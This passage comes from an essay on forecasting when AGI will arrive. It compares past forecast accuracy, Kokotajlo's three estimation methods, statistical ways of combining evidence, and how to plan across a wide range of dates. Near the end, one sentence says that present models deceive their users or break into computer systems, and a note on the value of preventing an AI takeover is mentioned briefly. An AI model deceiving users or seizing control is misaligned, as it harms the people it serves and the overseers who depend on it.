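Both sides can expect the economy to look fairly normal for the next year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt, and Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their own research before they transform anything else. Ordinary growth and employment figures in 2027 would therefore be about equally likely on either view. The adversarial collaboration also found that AI's near-term economic effects were not a strong crux.

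People can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. Some panellists attributed the rapid building to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would bring companies far more revenue without more staff. If capacity reaches 92 gigawatts, the result will do little to show which group was right.

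The panel also forecast when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 5% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. This forecast is more relevant to the dispute, because such companies would show that AI can replace most of an organisation without people first having to reorganise around it. But valuations only reflect what investors hope for, so large and lasting revenue would be better evidence.

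Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. If, by 2029, many hospitals let AI diagnose and treat patients without a doctor's approval, their argument will have failed where it should be strongest. Kokotajlo's view of the economy can be tested only once AI matches top human experts, so a lack of change before then is no evidence against him. If such AI has been available for two years and factories, building sites and government offices still work much as they did before, he will have underestimated how much people and institutions can slow change.

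### What past forecasts can settle

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

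| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
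| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had been more bullish than most. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. On an exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and people who see it as a gain of only two percentage points will forecast too small a gain next time.

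The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) describes mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists as both fascinated and uneasy.

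A miss this large is a good reason to distrust the same community's late dates for other milestones. The 2023 survey had already looked odd beside this forecast, because its respondents gave AI an even chance of doing every task better than people by 2047. If the respondents a year later held a similar view, they expected AI to reach that point seven years before it solved one famous problem. But a computer can check a proof, so the result is better evidence about the researchers' judgement than about how soon AI will learn work that a computer can't check.

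The 2022 tournament allows a more systematic comparison, because its organisers have now scored 38 of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on all four AI tests, specialists gave the actual result a higher probability than superforecasters did. For example, specialists gave an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did that month. The four likelihood ratios in the specialists' favour range from about 2.2 to 3.7. Their product, 65, would be overwhelming evidence only if the four results were independent, and they are far from independent because language models improving faster than expected would explain all of them. The true ratio may not be much higher than the 2 to 4 that a single result gives.

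Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. Both groups also overestimated some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least thirty times as much as they did. Those technologies depend on people building and buying equipment, so the errors are a mild warning against assuming that fast progress in AI models means equally fast adoption.

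The organisers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term views to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views of the risks by 2100. This may change as more questions are resolved. Even if it does, the forecasters who did best up to 2026 have shown only that they understood how quickly AI improves while people run the research. Nobody has a record of forecasting what happens when AI runs it, or how long people will keep their last few advantages over AI.

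The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists gave it 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the specialists by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters by 99/91, or about 1.09, if he hasn't.

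## What it would take to combine evidence about AGI dates

In August 2026 Kokotajlo forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder by three methods and got nearly the same date from each. He wrote that he was struck by how they had agreed "independently", and he became slightly more confident in his forecast. The range for climate sensitivity narrowed because separate lines of evidence agreed, so his forecast is a good test of whether the same approach can work for AGI.

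### Three ways to set one threshold

All three methods set the same number in the same model, which the AI Futures Project built. The model measures AI capability by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system, scaled up to allow for better software. It projects how fast effective compute will grow as companies buy chips and as people and AI do research. In the model, an Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a threshold, which nobody can observe in advance.

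To estimate the threshold from time horizons, the project extends the curve relating effective compute to METR's measurements. The forecaster guesses how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs and reads the matching effective compute off the curve.

The model already has a component that predicts how much AI speeds up programmers at each level of capability, so this coding uplift needs no separate curve. The forecaster fits the component to the present uplift and its growth rate, then uses it to find the capability level at which AI can do all the coding.

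The project compares the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses how much the leading developer will be earning when an Automated Coder first arrives. If the guess is 30 times present revenue and the past relationship holds, AI has to gain 22 points, which takes 18 months at the present pace of 15 points a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, AI has to gain 28 points, which takes 23 months.

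Each forecaster then takes a weighted average of the three distributions. The project gives uplift the most weight because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than what revenue or time horizon it would have. Kokotajlo gave uplift about half the weight, according to figures from the model's website that a reader quoted in the comments on the AI Futures Project's post. The uplift method alone gave him a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031.

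### How independent the methods are

The three methods all use the model's projection of how fast AI will improve. If progress slows to 10 points a year, the wait in the revenue example rises from 23 months to 34, and the dates from the other two methods also move later. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaced the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model with eight, which makes the main sources of doubt easier to see. The two that METR (2026) named are how to measure progress in software and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. Both affect all three of Kokotajlo's methods.

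The methods also share a forecaster, Kokotajlo, who guessed the inputs for each one before the project calculated the dates. But someone who has thought about timelines for years may sense which inputs lead to a familiar date. The project acknowledged that its members might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting its inputs.

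METR found that changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecaster could therefore adjust that parameter to make the time-horizon method agree with almost any date in between.

Finally, the methods draw on the same few AI systems. A model that is better at coding has a longer time horizon, helps programmers more and earns more money. If AI soon handled 95% of coding work but struggled for years with the rest, all three measures would rise steeply and give dates that were too early. One reader of the August post objected that even an enormous speed-up for programmers does not show that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI is taking over the work gradually, so the speed-up is a measure of how much is left. That reply is reasonable as long as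 the last part of the work is not much harder than the rest.

Revenue is the most independent of the three methods because the other two don't share some of its errors. As readers pointed out, a company can sell more of the same AI without improving it, and competition can lower prices while AI gets better. These are good reasons to give revenue little weight, but they also mean that its agreement with the other two methods is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other.

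Very close agreement can even be a sign of shared errors. The uplift method's 80% interval is four and a half years wide, which for a bell curve means a standard deviation of about 1.8 years. Three independent estimates with errors of that size would typically span about three years, but Kokotajlo's three gave basically the same date. That may be luck, or the inputs may have been less independent than they seemed. Most of the 4.5 years may also be uncertainty about future events that would affect every method alike, which agreement between the methods would not reduce.

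Kokotajlo took the score of *AI 2027* as further support, but that score measures progress against a scenario he helped write, and it includes estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

### Averaging and multiplying

The AI Futures Project averages its three distributions, whereas Sherwood and colleagues multiplied likelihoods. The two operations can give very different answers. If three identical bell curves have a standard deviation of σ, their average is the same curve again, with the same width. For multiplication, write each curve as proportional to

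exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²)

where x is the date and m is the centre of the curve. The product of the three is proportional to

exp(−3(x − m)² / 2σ²)

which is a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ/√3, or 58% of the original. When the curves have different centres, the choice matters even more, as the second row of this invented example shows:

| Distributions | 80% interval if averaged | 80% interval if multiplied |
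|---|---|---|
| Three curves centred on 2030, standard deviation 3 years | 2026–2034 | 2028–2032 |
| Two curves centred on 2028 and 2036, standard deviation 2 years | 2026–2038 | 2030–2034 |

In the second row, multiplying makes 2032 the most likely year, although 2032 is rather unlikely under each method alone. This is correct if both methods are sound measurements of the same thing and each is somewhat off. If one of them is wrong, the date is probably close to 2028 or 2036, as the average shows. Averaging therefore suits rival methods when nobody knows which to trust, while multiplying suits separate measurements whose errors are independent and fully stated.

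Multiplying the three distributions would overstate confidence in the August forecast, mostly because the methods share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, combining them reduces the standard deviation only to 93% of its original value. Each distribution is also a complete forecast that already includes the forecaster's prior, so multiplying them would count the prior three times. Some of the uncertainty is about future events, such as a war that cut off the supply of chips in 2027, which would delay the Automated Coder whichever method had set the threshold. It would be better to combine the evidence about the threshold first, and then apply the uncertain projection of progress once.

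Multiplication also lets overconfidence in any single line of evidence distort the combined estimate. If one method assigns zero probability to dates after 2035, the product does too, whatever the other methods imply. Sherwood and colleagues warned about this problem and said that estimating the risk of unexpected errors is ultimately subjective.

Averaging has the opposite fault of never narrowing the range just because the methods agree, even when they are partly independent and their agreement should increase confidence. Kokotajlo informally allowed for agreement between methods. His final 80% interval was more than a year narrower than the one from the uplift method alone, although part of the narrowing may come from the tighter distributions of the time-horizon and revenue methods.

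Kokotajlo's colleagues adjusted in the other direction. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Their caution seems better founded than Kokotajlo's added confidence, because an undiscovered flaw in the model would affect all three methods.

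### Other evidence and its shared errors

A full assessment would use more than one model's inputs. The main candidates each have typical errors, and most share some of them with another candidate:

| Evidence | Typical errors | Shares errors with |
|---|---|---|
| Task measurements | Tests are tidier than real work, and developers may train AI to do well on them | Company records that judge progress by test scores |
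| Experiments on productivity | They cover few tasks, and people who rely on AI may refuse to work without it | Company records, if both measure output by the amount of code |
| Computing power and spending | More chips may not supply the abilities that AI lacks, and investors can be wrong | Company forecasts and revenue |
| Revenue and economic output | They depend on prices and on how fast customers adopt AI | Spending, because sales help to pay for chips |
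| Records inside AI companies | Staff may overestimate their own speed, and companies choose what to publish | Staff surveys, task measurements |
| Past technologies | AI may not develop as they did | Computing power, if the forecaster adjusts for its growth |

Task measurements are the most precise of these, but high scores can be misleading. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option in a well-known test 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. They also report that OpenAI paid for the development of the mathematics test FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, without the knowledge of the mathematicians who wrote them. If developers tune their models to tests, the scores will be too high, and any forecasts that rely on them will be too optimistic for the same reason.

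Code records have a different bias. Epoch AI estimated how long the code in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken to write without AI. It noted that the apparent time saved overstates the real gain, because nobody would have written some of that code by hand. Suppose a programmer with AI writes in one day what would otherwise take ten, but only three days of that work would have been worth doing without AI. The tenfold time saving then greatly exaggerates the value of the extra code. If AI makes code longer or less useful, Epoch AI's calculation and Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's records err in the same direction, so their agreement would add little evidence.

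Spending is hard to treat as separate evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate computing power and investment among the most robust signals, but they also note that the boldest forecasts often come from the firms that invest the most. A firm may also spend heavily because it fears that a rival will reach AGI first. And if a prediction of early AGI persuades investors to buy chips, someone else can then cite those chips as evidence for early AGI.

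The same report overstates how independent surveys, prediction markets and computing models are. It calls them independent methods and treats the shift towards earlier dates as stronger because all three moved that way. But the people who answer surveys and bet on forecasts follow the same news and read the same models. The report itself warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. For a similar reason, Sherwood and colleagues did not count experts' opinions about climate sensitivity as a separate line of evidence.

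Past technologies come closest to an independent check. Tom Davidson's 2021 framework, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, uses variations on Laplace's law of succession, which says that after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt will succeed is 1/(n + 2). If every year since AI research began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt at AGI, the chance of success next year is 1 in 72. The chance of AGI is 12% within ten years and reaches 50% by about 2097.

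Davidson's assumptions about how hard AGI is and what counts as an attempt lead to earlier dates, around the middle of the century. Also accounting for the rapid growth in computing power can move the date into the 2030s. But most of that change comes from data about computing power, so the estimate is no longer an independent check on methods that use the same data.

### Evidence from an earlier case

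Evidence from past climates did the most to lower the upper end of the range for climate sensitivity. With an ice age, geologists can measure both what changed the climate and how the planet responded. AGI forecasters have no completed case like this to study, because there is no record of any civilisation building AGI.

The nearest thing is human evolution, which produced general intelligence without a designer, so engineers can presumably produce it too. In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a weakness in this argument. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we would see the same history whether it evolves on one in ten Earth-like planets or on almost none. They found better evidence in animals such as octopuses, crows and elephants, which evolved some traits of intelligence independently. According to Sarma and colleagues, Shulman and Bostrom concluded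 that the problem did not cripple the argument. But even if the argument is sound, it shows only that AGI is possible and gives no date.

Single fields offer cases closer to complete. In mathematics, AI has gone from school problems to proofs of famous conjectures, and researchers could measure how long each stage took. But AI masters some fields first because they suit it, so the fields available for study are probably the easy ones.

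Ajeya Cotra made the best-known attempt to get a date from biology. In a 2020 report, she made separate estimates of how much computation it might take to train transformative AI, based on the power of the human brain, the computation a person performs over a lifetime, and all the computation performed in the course of natural selection. She then projected when developers could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better software.

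Sarma and colleagues say that analyses with newer data put the central date at around 2030, twenty years earlier than Cotra's original median. Faster growth in computing power and better software account for this change. The biological part of the method, its most independent feature, contributed little to it.

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and how much this affects AGI dates depends on how fast the computation used for training grows. The amount used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold error in the estimated requirement moves the date by just over four years. If growth slows to one doubling every two years, the same error moves it by about 20 years. The comparison with biology also gives no reason to expect an AI trained with as much computation as a brain to be as capable as one. Jennifer Lin argued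 in a 2022 review, cited by Sarma and colleagues, that people who started with different views about such questions might be largely unmoved by the calculation.

Later forecasters kept much of Cotra's framework but dropped its comparisons with biology. Epoch AI described its model as most similar to Cotra's, but estimated the computation needed from patterns in how AI improves with more computing power and data. That model gave a median of around 2033 in March 2026. The August forecast also relies on effective compute, but sets its threshold from the performance and sales of existing AI. These newer methods make more use of observation, but draw on less evidence from outside the present AI boom.

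### What a joint assessment would need

People making a joint assessment would first have to choose one milestone, as the climate team chose one definition of sensitivity. This is harder for AGI, because different evidence is relevant to different milestones. Time horizons and coding uplift are useful for predicting an Automated Coder, while national output is almost no help. Output matters much more for the automation of all remote work, but then the assessors have to work out how AI gets from coding to everything else, which Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about. An Automated Coder or an AI researcher would be a more workable milestone, though the result would settle less of the disagreement over AGI.

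The forecast would also have to state its assumptions about what governments and companies will do. Even the AI Futures Project settled this for its own forecasts only in August. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the dates change under different investment and policy scenarios. An assessment could, for instance, give one distribution for development at full speed and another for a limit on the computing power available for training. The AI Futures Project took a step towards this that month by explicitly modelling the leading company's training run, so it can estimate the effect of such a limit.

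Outsiders would need far better data from AI companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record, in a standard format, how many experiments AI agents run, how long the experiments last, how often they fail and how much of the code AI writes. Companies could then share totals with trusted evaluators without revealing their methods. No company has much reason to go first, because sharing the data might help competitors or attract regulators' attention. METR's visit to Anthropic showed that outside access is possible, but the redactions would stop a second team from checking the result. Checking it would require giving several teams the same access.

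Finally, the assessors would have to rerun the calculation several times, leaving out a different line of evidence each time. The AI Futures Model's website already lets users switch between the three methods, but all three share the same projection of progress. A stricter test would replace that projection too. METR's eight-parameter model is a start, and METR concluded from it that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. But the smaller model also uses effective compute and the growth of automation, so both could be wrong for the same reason. Sarma and colleagues call for independent replication, models with different structures, and critics whose task is to make the leading forecasts fail.

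The most revealing rerun of the forecast would leave out all evidence from AI companies, including staff surveys, code records and revenue. It would use only outside tests, outside experiments, computing power and past technologies. If the range became much wider, readers would know how much the forecast depended on firms with an interest in the answer.

The time an assessment takes would also be a problem. The climate assessment appeared five years after the workshop that led to it. An AGI assessment that began now and took as long would come out at the end of 2031, later than the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave in August for an Automated Coder. Even yearly publication has proved slow. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 needed two updates before the end of that year.

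### Prospects for a consensus

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more hopeful. She compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence so that people with different starting views can agree on the rest. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. AI is changing too fast for such a slow process, as METR found when it tried to repeat its trial of AI coding tools.

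Cotra nevertheless thinks researchers may agree in time to support serious technical standards. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and those questions are now settled. Each new model gives researchers more to test, and people can see whose predictions came true. She expects the evidence to be much weaker than the evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but thinks consensus might be "dragged along at the speed of AI".

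Sarma and colleagues expect disagreement to last until AGI either arrives or "demonstrably fails to materialize". They also suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone would not settle the dispute.

The two views are compatible because Cotra is writing about the risks of AI, not about dates. Researchers can agree that present models deceive their users or can break into computer systems without agreeing on when AI will match people at everything. On dates, Sarma and colleagues have the stronger case. If AGI failed to arrive, that would take a very long time to become clear. Lifland's August forecast, for example, left a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would come after October 2070.

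## The case for planning on a wide range of dates

Governments, researchers and donors have to make plans now, whether or not forecasters ever agree on a date for AGI. In the Forethought article quoted earlier, Toby Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for the whole range, rather than side with short or long timelines, as public debate tends to encourage.

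### Ord's two reasons

Ord argues that people who commit to a narrow range of years have to believe that equally capable people who disagree with them are almost certainly wrong. But when two equals disagree, the other one sees things more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb well.

His other reason is that most forecasters already have wide distributions. Ord cites a collection of leading estimates that Epoch AI published in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. He also cites Kokotajlo's 80% interval, which ran from 2027 to after 2050. Anyone who planned only for 2027 to 2030 on Kokotajlo's authority would therefore have been far more confident than Kokotajlo was.

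Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He chose this milestone because he sees it as the deadline for making AI safe. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) is an interview recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in July, before METR published its findings about Anthropic. In it, Ord still gave 2038 but could not rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

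A wide distribution does not justify picking whichever date suits the planner. Ord illustrates the mistake with an imagined mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also consider no eruption credible.

As a rough starting point, Ord suggests averaging the probabilities in the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, rather than their dates. For an intelligence explosion before 2029, Kokotajlo's roughly 50% and Erdil's 20% average to 35%. Averaging their medians instead would give about 2034. A government that prepared only for 2034 would be unready in the case Kokotajlo thinks most likely.

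### Unequal records and shared information

Forecasters may not deserve equal weight. AI experts have recently done better than superforecasters by Todd's scoring, and company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates. But only very unequal weights change the average much. Counting Kokotajlo three times as much as Erdil raises it from 35% to about 43%, and the reverse lowers it to about 28%. A planner would have to take any of these probabilities seriously.

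Experts also share information. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Early in 2026 Wiblin recorded a video about why many experts had moved their dates later, but by the time he published it, opinion was already moving back toward earlier dates. When many people change their minds at the same time, they are probably reacting to the same few models and to one another.

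This weakens the case for trusting an average, but it does not justify a narrower range. If all the forecasters share an error, the differences between their forecasts will not show it, so the true uncertainty is larger than their combined distribution suggests.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accepts that the distribution should be wide but gives less weight to other experts' views. In a forum reply to Ord, he put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He did not think deferring to others should make his estimates much later.

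### How far to move towards an equal

Ord's first reason relates to a dispute in philosophy. Suppose two people have the same evidence, are about equally good at judging it, and reach different conclusions. According to the "equal weight view", each should count the other's opinion as much as their own, so if one gives a claim a probability of 50% and the other gives it 10%, both should move to 30%.

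Defenders of this view point out that rejecting it has the strange consequence that people can conclude they are better judges than their peers without any evidence. Suppose two friends judge a long series of close horse races, often disagree about the winner, and never learn the results. If each may be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree, each can eventually conclude that they are the better judge. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* concludes that equal weight, or something close to it, must be correct.

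Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues against the equal weight view, which says you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Kelly grants that the view works for thermometers. If yours reads 68 degrees and an equally reliable one reads 72, you have no reason to prefer yours. But evidence may leave room for more than one reasonable opinion. Suppose you give a hypothesis a 70% chance and already accept that a slightly lower figure would be just as reasonable. Meeting someone who holds the lower figure then gives you no reason to change yours. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of equal weight has to say that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational probability, and Kelly points out that even strict Bayesians rarely claim this.

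That claim is especially hard to believe about AGI dates, because people agree so little about the priors. Kelly's alternative, the "total evidence view", counts both the original evidence and the fact that someone disagrees. If METR's findings really do support an early date, Kokotajlo doesn't have to move all the way to 35%.

The trouble with this advice is that Kokotajlo and Erdil each think they have read the evidence correctly. They may not regard each other as equals on this subject, since they also disagree about related questions, such as how much research depends on experiments. The dispute matters less for a government minister who has not studied the evidence. The minister has no reading of their own to favour and has to rely mostly on the experts, so both views would probably lead to something like Ord's average.

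### Probabilities for events without precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, object to using some of these numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can use records of similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate how often large asteroids hit from physics and records of small impacts. A forecaster with neither similar cases nor a theory can point to a good record of past predictions. They argue that none of these works for human extinction caused by AI, because nothing similar has happened, no theory covers it, and a forecaster's record is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare events.

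They support the last point with a calculation. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, showing reliably that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts. Averaging forecasts does not help if most share the same bias. They also think a democratic government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it restricts what people do, and that a guess is not one.

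The objection is much weaker against AGI dates. Nobody in this debate thinks the chance of AGI within ten years is tiny, so the calculation about rare events hardly applies. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is more achievable, and that success at it is evidence of skill. They complain that the clearly defined milestones mean little. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only because the question defined this by performance in exams. Ord's milestone matters a great deal, but people could argue for years about whether AI has reached it.

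Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that everyone who discusses policy makes forecasts, including people who call a risk "negligible". Readers interpret words like that differently, but they can see from a number what someone believes and how that belief changes. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus at the time, gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The site's probability of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers published confident articles on both sides.

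The example does not fully answer the objection, because there have been many invasions but no AGI. But Hickman is right that leaving out the number does not remove the forecast. A government that starts a ten-year training programme is betting that the programme will still be useful in ten years, whether or not anyone writes down the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Ord recommends something similar for dates, but without that last condition.

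### Dividing effort by presidential term

A wide distribution does not by itself tell anyone what to work on. The answer also depends on how much their work would matter if AGI came at a given time, which people in this debate call leverage. One simple rule is to give each period a share of effort equal to

(probability × leverage) / (sum of probability × leverage over all periods)

This division is best if each doubling of the effort spent on a period brings the same improvement. If returns diminish more slowly than that, the best plan puts more of the effort into the leading period.

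With equal leverage, the shares are simply the probabilities. For Kokotajlo's older distribution by presidential term, four assumptions about leverage lead to very different plans:

| Leverage in each of the four periods | Current term | Next term | Third term | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1, 1) | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| Highest for early dates (3, 1, 1, ⅓) | 60% | 25% | 9% | 6% |
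| Highest in the middle (1, 2, 2, 1) | 19% | 47% | 18% | 16% |
| Highest for late dates (⅓, 1, 1, 3) | 7% | 27% | 10% | 56% |

The share for the current term ranges from 7% to 60% although the forecast never changes. Two people with identical timelines could therefore disagree completely about what to do. (The table shows how the method works, not what Kokotajlo would now advise.)

The multipliers in the second row come from Trevor Levin's post on the blog Multiplier. Levin agrees with Greenblatt that work matters more if AGI comes soon, because few people are working on the problem now and they have a good idea of which companies, methods and politicians will be involved. Levin adapted the numbers from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and warns that they could be completely wrong.

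Levin replaces the date of AGI with the dates of the most important decisions about AI, some of which people will make years before or after AGI arrives. Greenblatt estimated that about 15% of that importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Levin applies these shares to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year through 2036. Counting each percent as a point, the person can work on all 60 points before 2037 if they skip the degree. If they take it, they miss the first 15 points but the other 45 count 1.4 times, so the degree narrowly wins, by 63 to 60. After Levin adjusts for leverage, the three shares become 44%, 24% and 19%, and the degree loses heavily, by 87 to 60.

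Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, finds that leverage depends on the kind of work. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a very fast transition could leave a few people with most of the power. Preventing a takeover is therefore worth more in the 2035 case, and concentrating on the 2027 case makes sense only if a researcher could reduce the risk at least 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in that case.

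According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly do this because they can start at once. Donors probably can't, since new projects need time before they can use large sums well, so the third row of the table suits them better. The last row suits people trying to improve the future that follows if humans stay in control. Their work matters most, according to the note, if AGI is more than ten years away.

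### Whether early work keeps its value

Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at early dates is usually still useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AGI comes early. A team that learns to monitor today's AI agents will have trained staff and tested methods if AGI arrives in 2035, but a research programme that would produce its first results in 2035 won't help if AGI arrives in 2028.

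This is the strongest reply to Ord, because it applies even to people who share his dates. How much it matters depends on how much value a project keeps if AGI comes at a different time than the project was planned for. Suppose there is a 28% chance that AGI comes in the current term. A project aimed at that term is worth 1 if AGI comes then and 0.6 if it comes later. A slower project is worth 0.2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

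- The early project is worth 0.28 × 1 + 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.71 on average.
- The slow project is worth 0.28 × 0.2 + 0.72 × 1 = 0.78.

The slow project is worth slightly more, even though less of its value carries over. The early project would have to keep about 69% of its value in the later case to match it. If work also matters three times as much in the current term, the early project is worth clearly more, at 1.27 to 0.89. So Greenblatt's argument from transfer works only if the rate of transfer is high or if it is combined with his argument about leverage.

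Some early work may also do harm if AGI comes late. Ord worries that safety advocates will compromise their principles to please the politicians and companies now in power, and that predictions of imminent AGI will discredit them if those predictions turn out to be wrong. Greenblatt thinks these harms are usually small.

### Books, fields and institutions

Ord's main example of a slow project is a book. He allows about five years for an author to plan, sell, write and publish it, and for readers to act on it. He put the chance that transformative AI would come within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that risk. It is still the better choice if, without the risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the author's best quick project.

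In the interview with Wiblin, Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, so it would need to do twice as much good to make up for the loss. Kokotajlo's older distribution also implies a loss of about half, since its median was about four years away. But Ord thinks some slow projects could do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives, and for those even a 50% loss hardly matters.

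The large multiples come from growth. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now employs hundreds of people. Ord knows of these cases because they succeeded. Most new organisations and fields do not grow like this, so the expected multiple for a typical slow project must be much lower.

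Longer timelines also make different projects worthwhile. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, other companies may lead the industry, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if transformative AI is ten years away. Planners who wait for a clearer date before starting such projects will start too late, although some other measures can wait for warning signs.

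Ord wants governments and the AI safety community to make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, while individuals specialise in what they do best rather than prepare for every date. He thinks that governments do too little to prepare for early dates, and that people already working on AI safety may do too little to prepare for late ones. Greenblatt thinks most of those people should focus on early dates. Levin, whose multipliers heavily favour early dates, suspects the field's current division of effort is about right.

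## Which decisions can wait for warning signs

A government that does not know when AGI will arrive can put off some measures until it sees signs that AGI is close, but only if the signs come early enough. Governments have faced the same problem in climate policy for decades, having to decide how far to cut emissions without knowing how sensitive the climate is.

### Adjusting climate policy to observed warming

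In October 2007, when Roe and Baker published their paper on the long tail of high sensitivities, the climate scientists Myles Allen and David Frame wrote a commentary on what it meant for policy. They argued that governments did not need to know an upper limit on climate sensitivity and should not fix a permanent target for carbon dioxide. Governments could instead set a provisional target, watch how fast the planet warmed, and lower the target if warming was worse than expected. Allen added that our descendants, if they were sensible enough to do this, probably wouldn't care how sensitive the climate is, because they would already have limited the damage.

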